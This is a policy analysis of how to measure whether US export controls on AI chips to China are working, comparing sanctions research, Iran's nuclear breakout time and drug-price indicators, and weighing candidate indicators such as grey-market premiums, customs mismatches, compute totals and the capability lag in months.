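Renting grew over the same period. According to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot, people familiar with the arrangements said that companies including Alibaba and ByteDance had been steadily moving training to South-East Asia since April 2025. Although the timing suggests that the H20 ban was responsible, the H20 is slow at training, so losing it would be a strange reason to train abroad. Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips were becoming available in foreign data centres, and in May the United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited such rentals. Either change could have caused the move without the ban. The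 sources gave no quantities, so it is unclear how much of the shift towards renting was displacement.

DeepSeek reportedly kept training in China because it had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the latest bans. Russia seems to have prepared similarly. Its monthly imports of integrated circuits from the Netherlands had tripled by December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. Such stockpiles can hide a ban's effect for a year or more, until the chips wear out or become outdated.

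Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a company that loses $100 million worth of chips and spends another $100 million on smuggled ones can replace half to two-thirds of what it lost. Large companies can afford to spend more, but then they have less money for engineers, electricity or other chips.

### Since November 2026

The new rule on remote access has been in force for only a few weeks, and existing rentals can continue without a licence until February 2027. The best early sign of a shift is that Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal and looked for chips in Europe in the same month. This may be displacement, but Moonshot could have started looking in Europe before the rule came out. Moving there would not avoid the rule either, because it also applies to European data centres. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens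 AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists how officials will measure success as one of the questions the rule leaves open.

Everything else about the rule's effect on other channels is prediction. Suppose the rule eventually blocks 513,000 H100e, half of the 1,026,000 that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies were renting. The last column assumes, as before, that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months.

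| Replacement rate | Replaced (H100e) | Net loss (H100e) | Delay to Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 103,000 | 410,000 | Just under two months |
| 90% | 462,000 | 51,000 | About a week |

Smugglers would struggle to supply 462,000 H100e quickly, since that is slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all they had brought in by the end of 2025. Huawei would struggle too, because it is short of memory. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be more than enough, but only if Beijing admitted them. Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, which the rule apparently still allows, if they accepted the greater risk of American surveillance. The replacement rate may therefore depend mainly on Chinese import policy and on whether Washington restricts those domestic rentals.

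The rule should also make enforcement against smuggling more effective. A developer that lost a smuggled shipment in 2025 could rent a large cluster in Johor instead, but may not be able to in 2027. If it can't, ten seizures in 2027 would deprive developers of more computing power than ten seizures of the same size in 2025, though BIS would report the same number.

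## How sanctions and non-proliferation researchers measure effect

Governments keep good records of the sanctions they impose but not of what those sanctions achieve. Researchers have tried to measure the effects since the 1980s, and they still disagree about how often sanctions work. Specialists in nuclear weapons and illegal drugs have done better in one respect, because each group has found a quantity that tracks the outcome fairly closely.

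### A third of cases or a twentieth

The best-known count of sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who collected cases going back to 1914. The third edition of their study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government that imposed the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success. Since 4 × 2 is only 8, a case needs at least 3 on both scales, meaning that the government achieved part of its goal and that sanctions made a substantial contribution.

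The 1990 edition covered 115 cases and found 40 successes, or about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what was demanded, the threat or use of sanctions came before the concession, and there was no more credible explanation for it.

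His reasons for rejecting the other 35 show how much each part of the definition matters. The next table starts with his five successes and adds back the cases he rejected, one group at a time.

| Cases counted as successes | Running total | Share of 115 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions clearly worked | 5 | 4% |
| Adding cases with unclear causes or results | 8 | 7% |
| Adding trade disputes in which the target gave way | 12 | 10% |
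| Adding cases that force or a threat of force decided | 30 | 26% |
| Adding cases without a meaningful concession | 40 | 35% |

Just over half of the difference comes from the 18 cases involving force. The two sides mostly agree on what happened in these cases but disagree about the cause. For example, the Netherlands suspended aid to Suriname in December 1982 after the military regime there killed 15 of its opponents, and the regime eventually gave way. Hufbauer and his co-authors cite this as a case where sanctions contributed substantially, while Pape credits a guerrilla war. Elliott replied that sanctions can deserve credit even if a government also used other means, but Pape held to his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

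Pape quotes the political scientist David Baldwin, who used a looser definition than either and thought that making a target suffer for refusing was already a partial success. Pape objected that sanctions could then never fail. An agency that reports every penalty as a result has the same problem. Hufbauer also rejects this definition, although he admits in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* that his own standards are "tolerant". He wrote in 2014 that the sanctions on Iran and Russia would be huge successes if judged by economic pain, but he graded both as marginal failures because Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions and Russia had not left Crimea.

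Neither success rate is much use for judging chip controls, because their main aim is not to make China change a policy. Pape would call them a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military capabilities. He left embargoes out of his count and thought they needed a different measure. He argued that the pressure of ordinary sanctions should be measured by lost national income, and that of economic warfare by its effect on military production. For chip controls, the equivalent measure is the capability of the models that Chinese developers can build.

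The dispute about credit does carry over to chip controls. Suppose Chinese models are still a year behind American ones in 2028. Under the first definition, the controls would be a success if they had contributed substantially to that gap. Pape would ask whether Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s explained the gap better.

### Threats that never become sanctions

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments actually imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that this hides many successes. A government that believes the threat and would rather give in than suffer sanctions will give in before they start. Sanctions therefore tend to be imposed on governments that care too much about the issue to yield or that think the threat is a bluff. Because these governments are the hardest targets, their response is a poor guide to how well the policy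 works overall.

Secret threats are hard to study, so Drezner examined American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, in which officials usually have to announce a threat formally. He found 195 cases.

| | Cases | Significant concessions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened only | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| Imposed | 60 | 25 | 42% |
| Total | 195 | 115 | 59% |

Counting only imposed sanctions would miss 90 of the 115 successes. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats worked but none of the seven sanctions did. The percentages may not apply to security disputes, because a demand to protect dolphins from fishing nets is very different from a demand to give up a weapons programme. Drezner also mentions a bias in the other direction, since governments may not make threats they expect to fail.

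Prosecutions show the same problem more clearly. BIS would have no smuggling cases to report if every potential smuggler expected to be caught and so didn't smuggle, but also if it deterred nobody and detected nothing.

To see what happens between these extremes, suppose 200 people each plan to smuggle chips, and each drops the plan if the chance of detection exceeds the limit they can accept. These limits are spread evenly between 0% and 50%.

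| Chance of detection | Schemes attempted | Cases | Undetected schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 9 | 171 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As detection improves, the number of cases first rises and then falls. Nine cases could mean that 171 schemes went undetected or that 11 did. An agency that improved detection from 25% to 45% would report 64% fewer cases, and Congress might well mistake the drop for a failure.

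### What GAO found

American agencies have mostly not tried to find out whether their sanctions work. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) found that the Treasury, State and Commerce departments studied the effects of particular sanctions, for example on a country's trade, but had not determined whether the sanctions achieved their purpose and were not required to do so. Officials said it was hard to separate the effects of sanctions from other causes, goals changed over time and reliable data were often missing.

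Six years later, GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) found that no agency had written down specific objectives with measurable outcomes and targets for the measures against Russia. To identify the aims, the auditors had to read nearly 300 press releases, along with rules and other documents. They sorted the aims into three groups: damaging Russia's economy, hindering its war effort and holding its supporters accountable.

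Commerce did measure some effects. It estimated that in 2023 Russia had wanted to import about $5 billion more in critical goods than it obtained, and that Russia was paying more than twice as much for microelectronics as before the war. But the department had never set a target for either figure, so nobody could say whether either result was good.

GAO suggested, among other things, a target for Russia's imports of the 50 types of goods it most needs for the war. Adjusted for inflation, the world's reported exports of these goods to Russia fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, a drop of 40%, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023, still 33% below 2021. Commerce would have met a target of a 30% cut in both years and missed a target of 50% in both. The choice of goods also matters, because imports of the most sensitive types kept falling in 2023 while the total rose.

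Even when a policy has a clear target, researchers still have to estimate what would have happened without it. For Russia, GAO used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries whose economies had together behaved like Russia's from 2017 to 2021. The mix consisted of Poland, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan. After the invasion, Russian growth was about six percentage points lower than the mix's in 2022, but there was no statistically significant difference in 2023 and 2024.

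The method can't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war, since both began at the same time. Growth is also a doubtful measure of a war economy. Russian military spending roughly doubled as a share of GDP, and building a tank adds to GDP even if the tank is destroyed a month later. Chinese AI would be even harder to study this way, because it is difficult to think of any mix of other countries whose AI sectors together resemble China's.

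Commerce officials told GAO that the effect of export controls is hard to measure. GAO accepted this but thought targets were still possible, and Commerce agreed to set them. The State Department agreed only in part, and by May 2025 its economics office had stopped analysing the Russia measures because it lacked resources.

### Nephew's pain and resolve

Richard Nephew was the lead sanctions expert on the American team that negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme. In *The Art of Sanctions* (2018), he proposed that governments track both the pain sanctions cause and the target's resolve to carry on regardless while the sanctions are in force. Sanctions work when pain overcomes resolve, so a government that measures only pain can't tell how close it is to success.

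Nephew wanted governments to first decide what they were trying to achieve and the least they would accept in return for lifting the sanctions. They should then study where the target is vulnerable and how much it cares about the disputed policy, increase the pain where it is vulnerable, and keep checking their assumptions about both pain and resolve. He also wanted them to tell the target clearly what would end the sanctions, accept from the start that the plan might fail, and be ready to change course.

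Pain is fairly easy to measure. In Iran it showed in falling oil exports, a weaker currency and higher food prices. Resolve is much harder to measure, because analysts have to infer it from speeches, budgets and the behaviour of negotiators. The reasoning can also become circular, since analysts can conclude that Iran's resolve broke if it gives in and that the pain was too small if it doesn't. The framework can therefore fit any result unless officials write down beforehand what would count as weakening resolve.

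Resolve also works differently when a government wants to deny a capability rather than win a concession. Chip controls can succeed without Chinese leaders agreeing to anything. But their resolve affects how much they spend on replacing American chips, so more painful controls may also speed up the replacement. Nephew's advice to state the aim first and decide what failure would look like applies to both kinds of policy.

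### Iran's breakout time

The negotiations with Iran relied on a more precise measure called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb. It combines the number of centrifuges, their performance and the uranium already in stock into one figure.

The calculation starts with the amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that bombs need, as a rough guide to what a first bomb would take. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% contains that much. Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) and estimate the time as

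work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. If each performed about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, together they could perform about 4,550 SWU a year. The enrichment work still needed depends heavily on the starting material.

| Starting material | Work for one bomb | Time with 5,060 old centrifuges |
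|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| Power-station fuel (3.67%) | 1,460 SWU | Just under 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 290 SWU | About 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 75 SWU | About 6 days |

Most of the enrichment work goes into the early stages, because natural uranium contains so much of the unwanted isotope. This is why the deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. Iran could keep about 200 kilograms of uranium at 3.67%, roughly a quarter of what it would need to make a bomb starting from that level. Using this stock would save about 940 SWU and cut the time needed from 14 months to just under 12. The Obama administration said the deal extended breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

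Breakout time proved useful after the United States left the deal in 2018, because the number of sanctions and the economic harm they caused would have suggested that the policy was going well. Washington imposed many new sanctions and Iran's oil exports fell steeply, but Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days.

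Breakout time has several weaknesses. It covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium, and building a usable weapon would take months longer, or more than a year for one that fits on a missile. It also changes little once the stock is large. Iran needed about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% for one bomb, and by June 2025 it had more than 400. Enriching enough for a first bomb would have taken days with either amount, but the larger stock was enough for nine or ten. Breakout time can also miss future threats. The deal let Iran do some research on better centrifuges, which hardly affected breakout time while the limits held but would have shortened it later.

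Estimating how soon a country could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb depends above all on someone counting its centrifuges and weighing its uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the location of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. The formula was still valid, but nobody outside Iran had reliable numbers to put into it.

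### The price of a pure gram

Drug seizures are as ambiguous as BIS's case counts, since a record year may only mean there were more shipments to catch. Agencies told GAO that it is nearly impossible to assess how far sanctions reduce the supply of narcotics. Price is a better indicator of scarcity, because users will pay more for a drug if enforcement makes it scarce while demand stays the same.

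But the street price can mislead, because dealers often keep the price of a bag steady and change the drug's purity. If a $100 gram is 50% pure, a pure gram costs $200. If a $100 gram is 80% pure the next year, a pure gram costs $125, so the drug has become 37.5% cheaper at the same street price.

For the American series, researchers have used Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) records of undercover purchases, which give the price paid and the purity measured in a laboratory. They have to adjust for discounts on large purchases. They also usually use the purity a buyer could have expected at that time and place, since nobody can tell how pure a drug is by looking at it.

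*The Temporal Relationship Between Drug Supply Indicators* (2013), by Dan Werb and colleagues, compares drug prices with seizures. Between 1990 and 2007, the US price, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by 81% for heroin and 86% for cannabis. From 1990 to 2010, seizures of heroin rose by 29% and those of cannabis more than fivefold. Someone judging enforcement by seizures alone would have concluded that it was improving, even though both drugs became much cheaper. Cocaine fits this pattern less well, because its price fell by 80% but seizures also fell, by about half.

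A crackdown in 1995 shows that price can also be used to measure success. American authorities shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (2009), by Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and so did felony arrests for methamphetamine. Judged by arrests, the usual measure, the authorities' most successful operation would have looked like a decline in enforcement. Traffickers then found other supplies, and the price returned to normal within four months and purity nearly recovered within 18.

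Price has its own weaknesses as a measure. It falls when demand falls, which probably explains part of the long decline for cocaine. The DEA bought drugs to build cases, not to sample the market fairly. The economist Joel Horowitz found that DEA agents and local police in Washington, D.C. had recorded different price trends for cocaine. Officials can also choose which dates to compare. In November 2005 the White House drug office announced that the price of cocaine had risen 19% between February and September. By October 2006 it was 11% below its February 2005 level.

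### Conditions for a useful indicator

Nobody can judge an indicator without a stated aim, yet GAO's auditors had to work out the aims of the Russia measures from press releases. People judging by different aims can also reach opposite conclusions. According to the Atlantic Council, Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 22% in the first eleven months of 2025, while its arms industry kept expanding. These results are encouraging if the aim is to reduce Russia's income but discouraging if it is to weaken its army. A government should also name the result it would regard as failure, as Nephew advises, because officials can otherwise describe almost any later figure as progress.

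Measuring effect also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Similar countries can provide one, as in GAO's study, and so can a sudden change in policy like the 1995 crackdown. Where neither is available, analysts can publish a forecast before a rule takes effect and check it afterwards. But forecasts can be badly wrong. In December 2023 the Treasury estimated that Russia's economy was 5% smaller than people had predicted before the invasion. Four months later it put the gap at a little over 2%, mainly because the International Monetary Fund had revised its own figures.

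The third condition is that the measure must be hard for either the agency or its target to manipulate. Goodhart's law applies to outcome measures as well as to case counts. If drug agents' careers depended on a high street price, they could pay more in their undercover purchases. It helps if a separate body collects the data and publishes the whole series on fixed dates, so that nobody can pick a favorable eight-month period.

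It is harder to stop the target from manipulating a measure. Breakout time has a clear aim, and analysts can estimate what it would have been without a deal by rerunning the formula with the centrifuges and uranium that Iran would probably have had. But breakout time is reliable only while Iran lets inspectors count the centrifuges.

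## Which indicators would track frontier capability

AI chip controls have no equivalent to breakout time, which gave negotiators with Iran one number that inspectors could check. The nearest candidate is the lag, the number of months by which Chinese AI models trail American ones, but it depends on much besides chips and responds to them slowly. Prices, trade statistics and estimates of computing power respond sooner, but they are less direct measures of what a finished model can do.

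### What Chinese buyers pay

If controls make chips scarce in China, buyers there should pay more than buyers elsewhere. The grey-market premium is the difference as a percentage of the price elsewhere. A server that costs $300,000 in Singapore and $450,000 in Shenzhen carries a premium of 50%. The comparison with Singapore matters because chips are short almost everywhere. If a worldwide shortage raised the two prices to $400,000 and $600,000, the Shenzhen price would have risen by $150,000, but the premium would still be 50%.

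Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a premium of 50% to 100%. Newer evidence is patchy. The mainland Chinese quote for an H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, but calculating a premium would require a price for the same server abroad. China's refusal to allow H200 imports could also explain the rise just as well as US actions could.

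The gap between what Chinese and other customers pay to rent the same chips would be a better test of the November rule. Suppose a Chinese developer and a Malaysian bank both paid $3 an hour for the same kind of chip in the same Johor data centre before the rule. If the rule works, the developer might have to pay $5 to one of the few providers with a licence, while the bank's price falls to $2.80 because the data centre has chips to spare. A worldwide shortage would raise both prices, so it couldn't easily produce a gap of $2.20. Nobody seems to publish such a comparison.

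Researchers could collect both prices cheaply by asking for quotes every week, much as CNAS searched Chinese marketplaces for advertisements. They should probably not work for BIS, which would look better if the premium rose and could choose the most expensive quotes. Sellers can also distort the figure by advertising chips they don't have. And some suppliers ration instead of raising prices, which a price index would not detect. *US-Chinese AI model*, from UDLAP's Observatorio Global, reports that by July 2026 Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

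### Trade statistics that disagree

Some smuggling leaves a gap between two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such a gap can arise because sending restricted chips to China breaks American law, but bringing them in generally doesn't break Chinese law, so a smuggler who misreports a shipment to Malaysian customs may have no reason to misreport it to Chinese customs.

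At $30,000 a chip, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 107,000 chips. That is a substantial part of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved through all countries by then.

Epoch AI describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling, and it also has innocent explanations. Malaysia builds servers as well as importing them. TrendForce (2025) mentions new Super Micro capacity in Johor that could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Customs offices usually record an import under the country where it was made and an export under its last known destination. If a Malaysian-built server goes to a distributor in Singapore and then to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Analysts could test this explanation by looking for the missing servers in Singapore's and Hong Kong's figures.

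Customs data can also give an early warning. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year before. The data gave investigators a reason to look at Malaysia, but it could not show whether the surge came from smuggling, the country's data-centre boom or buyers hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule.

The data are free and monthly, but they use broad categories that mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Malaysia may have better records. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). But once smugglers know that someone is comparing the two sets of records, they can misdescribe the goods at both ends or go through a country that publishes nothing. A shrinking mismatch could therefore mean less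 smuggling or better concealment, and chip rentals never appear in it.

### Total computing power and the largest cluster

The most direct measure of supply is the computing power that Chinese companies can use, broken down by channel. ChinaTalk's estimate of the total for the end of 2025 was 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

The total means little without a comparison, because the world's stock is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China could acquire twice as much as the year before and still get a smaller share of what was sold. China's share of the world total is more informative, but it depends on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in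 the United States. ChinaTalk put China's share at more than an eighth, partly because it counted chips rented abroad.

H100e is also becoming a worse unit for measuring capacity to run models. In one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI measured agent capacity with a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A regulator would do best to publish two totals, one for training and one for running models.

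Only cloud providers know how much they rent to Chinese customers, so Commerce would have to require them to report it. Without those reports, independent researchers can produce little better than a lower bound, and the Federal Reserve (2026) says its own data on Chinese clusters should be read as one. Customers can also hide their identities behind shell companies. An agency that made its own estimates could choose assumptions that make its enforcement look more effective, for example by assuming a higher detection rate for smuggling.

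A national total can't show whether any one developer has enough chips in one place to train a frontier model, so a second measure should track the largest cluster a single Chinese developer can use. The best recent evidence is indirect. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Horinger may serve many customers, and a developer might have a bigger cluster abroad. The largest rental mentioned so far with a published chip count is Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan, about 38,000 H100e.

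Analysts can estimate a data centre's size from satellite photographs and its power supply without anyone's permission, but they can't see who is using it. A developer could spread its work over ten ordinary buildings. The November rule counts "linked" data centres together to prevent this, and the indicator would need the same definition of "linked". The indicator will matter less if developers get better at training across distant sites, or if they use more of their computing power for agents, which don't need to run in one building.

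### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. The next table compares some of Epoch's training compute estimates with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale.

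| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated (China) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

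Training compute is a poor measure of capability. Kimi K2 Thinking used less than 1% as much compute as Grok 4 and scored only about two points lower, while DeepSeek-V3 used a sixth as much as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher. Epoch AI calls the training compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but the differences are large enough to support the conclusion anyway.

The measure is more useful for explaining a result. If a Chinese model catches up while using little computing power, its developer must have had better methods, better data or another model's outputs to train on. But estimates of computing power depend on developers publishing the size of their models and training data. Most American companies have stopped doing so, and Chinese ones could stop too. A developer can also understate its figures to look efficient or to conceal smuggled chips.

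### The lag in months

To calculate a lag, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score and finds when an American model first reached it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the same score at the end of March, so DeepSeek was eight months behind. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

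The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and makes its own estimates of their capability. In its statistical model, the odds that an AI model solves a task depend only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. Each additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

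Later estimates of the lag are mostly a little shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an American one from the previous December. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put that model at least four months behind and probably six. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as a model Anthropic had released in June. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind in this field, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

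Most careful estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. Headlines varied far more. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited a ranking in which it beat the best American models at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website or program that users see. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest American models at cyber tasks. Both findings can be true because a model may match the frontier in one skill and be months behind in another.

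Gaps expressed in percentages or points are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) gives the Stanford AI Index's figure for the spring as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called about 3% a record low in October. Such figures depend on how many easy tests go into the average. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics test, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test.

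The same model can also appear to fall further behind within weeks. In late October, the Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro three points behind the best American model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By 4 December the gap was 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models, a change in the index or both could explain the difference. EconoTimes also reports a lag of just 93 days on a different index.

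A lag that stays the same in months can hide a growing gap in capability, because the frontier doesn't always advance at the same rate. Epoch AI found that American models gained about 14 points a year on its index after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gap equals about seven months. But in 2026, when open-weight models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones, Epoch AI measured the lag as four months, so the frontier must have been moving almost twice as fast. It would therefore be sensible to publish the gap in both months and index points.

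Developers can make the lag look shorter by training for well-known tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about two months behind, compared with eight on CAISI's. In its own paper, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months. CAISI reduces this kind of gaming by choosing its tests before it sees the results and keeping some of them private.

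CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also houses BIS and would like the controls to look successful. The Decoder pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it staying about the same. Using several independent estimates helps protect against bias in any one of them. None of them covers unreleased models, so the real lag could be longer or shorter.

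The candidates compare as follows.

| Indicator | Latest public value | Who could collect it | How it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-market premium | Roughly 50–100% | Independent price researchers | Rises when Beijing blocks imports or demand grows | Fake advertisements; selective quotes |
| Gap in rental prices | No public series | Price researchers, cloud providers | Suppliers may ration instead | Side payments; shell customers |
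| Trade mismatch | $3.8 billion against $0.6 billion, China and Malaysia, 2024–25 | Anyone with customs data | Re-exports and local manufacturing; no rentals | False descriptions at both ends |
| Computing power by channel | 2.8 million H100e at end of 2025 (range 1.8–4.8 million) | Commerce, from providers' reports | H100e ignores memory; hidden rentals | Shell companies; convenient assumptions |
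| Largest cluster for one developer | Unknown; Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity | Satellite analysts, providers | Several customers may share a site | Splitting work among buildings |
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Qwen3-Max (2025, speculative) | Researchers, from developers' papers | Better methods reduce the need for it | Secrecy or understatement |
| Capability lag | About 4–8 months in 2026 | CAISI, UK AISI, Epoch AI | Many causes besides chips; unreleased models | Training for the tests |

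### Why a shorter lag need not mean that controls failed

The lag between Chinese and American models can shrink because more chips leak through the controls, because Chinese developers find better methods or copy American models, or because American progress slows. Commentators were already arguing about the cause in 2026. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts offered other explanations, including efficiency.

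An invented example shows why the lag alone can't settle the argument. It assumes that capability depends only on "effective computing power", the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. In the first year, an American developer has 800 units of chips and a Chinese developer has 100, both with an efficiency of 1. American effective computing power is eight times as large and doubles every three months, so the Chinese developer lags by three doublings, or nine months.

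In an ordinary second year, both would quadruple their chips and their efficiency, and the lag would stay at nine months. If the lag fell to six months instead, any of these four sets of numbers would account for the drop.

| What happened in the second year | US chips | US efficiency | Chinese chips | Chinese efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More smuggling or renting | 3,200 | 4 | 800 | 4 |
| Better Chinese methods, or copying | 3,200 | 4 | 400 | 8 |
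| Tighter controls, but much better methods or more copying | 3,200 | 4 | 200 | 16 |
| Slower American progress | 1,600 | 2 | 400 | 4 |

In the first three rows, the American developer has 12,800 units of effective computing power and the Chinese developer has 3,200. The Chinese developer is therefore two doublings behind, and each doubling takes three months, so it lags by six months. In the last row it is only one doubling behind, but American progress has slowed and a doubling takes six months, so the lag is the same.

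The controls worked in the third row. Without them, the Chinese developer would have had 400 units of chips. At an efficiency of 16, that would have given it 6,400 units of effective computing power and a lag of three months. The controls therefore doubled the lag, from three months to six, in a year when the published figure fell from nine to six. (This assumes that the developer would have been just as efficient with more chips. Scarcity may have pushed it to improve.)

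An analyst who also knew how many chips each side had could tell the first three rows apart. The last row would stand out because American progress is easy to observe directly, and because the lead fell from three doublings to one, a bigger drop than the change in months suggests. Even perfect data on chips and models could not separate better methods from copying, since both appear as efficiency. Telling them apart would take other evidence, such as American developers' query records. A model's uneven results may also be a sign of copying. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyber exploits, presumably because a model trained on another's answers can learn only the skills those answers contain.

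Real data on chips are much less precise than in the example. The top of ChinaTalk's range is 2.7 times the bottom, a difference of about 1.4 doublings. At three months a doubling, that is just over four months, which is more than the whole change in the lag that the analyst is trying to explain. Better estimates of computing power would therefore improve attribution more than better tests of models would.

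### From early signs to final results

The indicators are most useful when read in the order that a policy change should affect them. If the November rule works, contracts and rental prices should change first. Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia is one such sign. After the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals, the amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent should fall. Customs records and the grey-market premium would help show whether the companies were replacing it with smuggled chips. The largest training runs might shrink, or grow more slowly, later in 2027, and the lag might change in 2028.

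This order also helps show where the rule is failing. If Chinese customers are still paying the same rental prices as everyone else in mid-2027, the rule probably isn't restricting them, and this can be seen without waiting for next year's models. If their prices rise but their total computing power stays on its earlier trend, they are probably finding chips elsewhere. If computing power falls and the lag doesn't grow, better methods or copying may have made up for the loss, or it may be too early to tell. BIS would have to publish its forecast for each stage beforehand.

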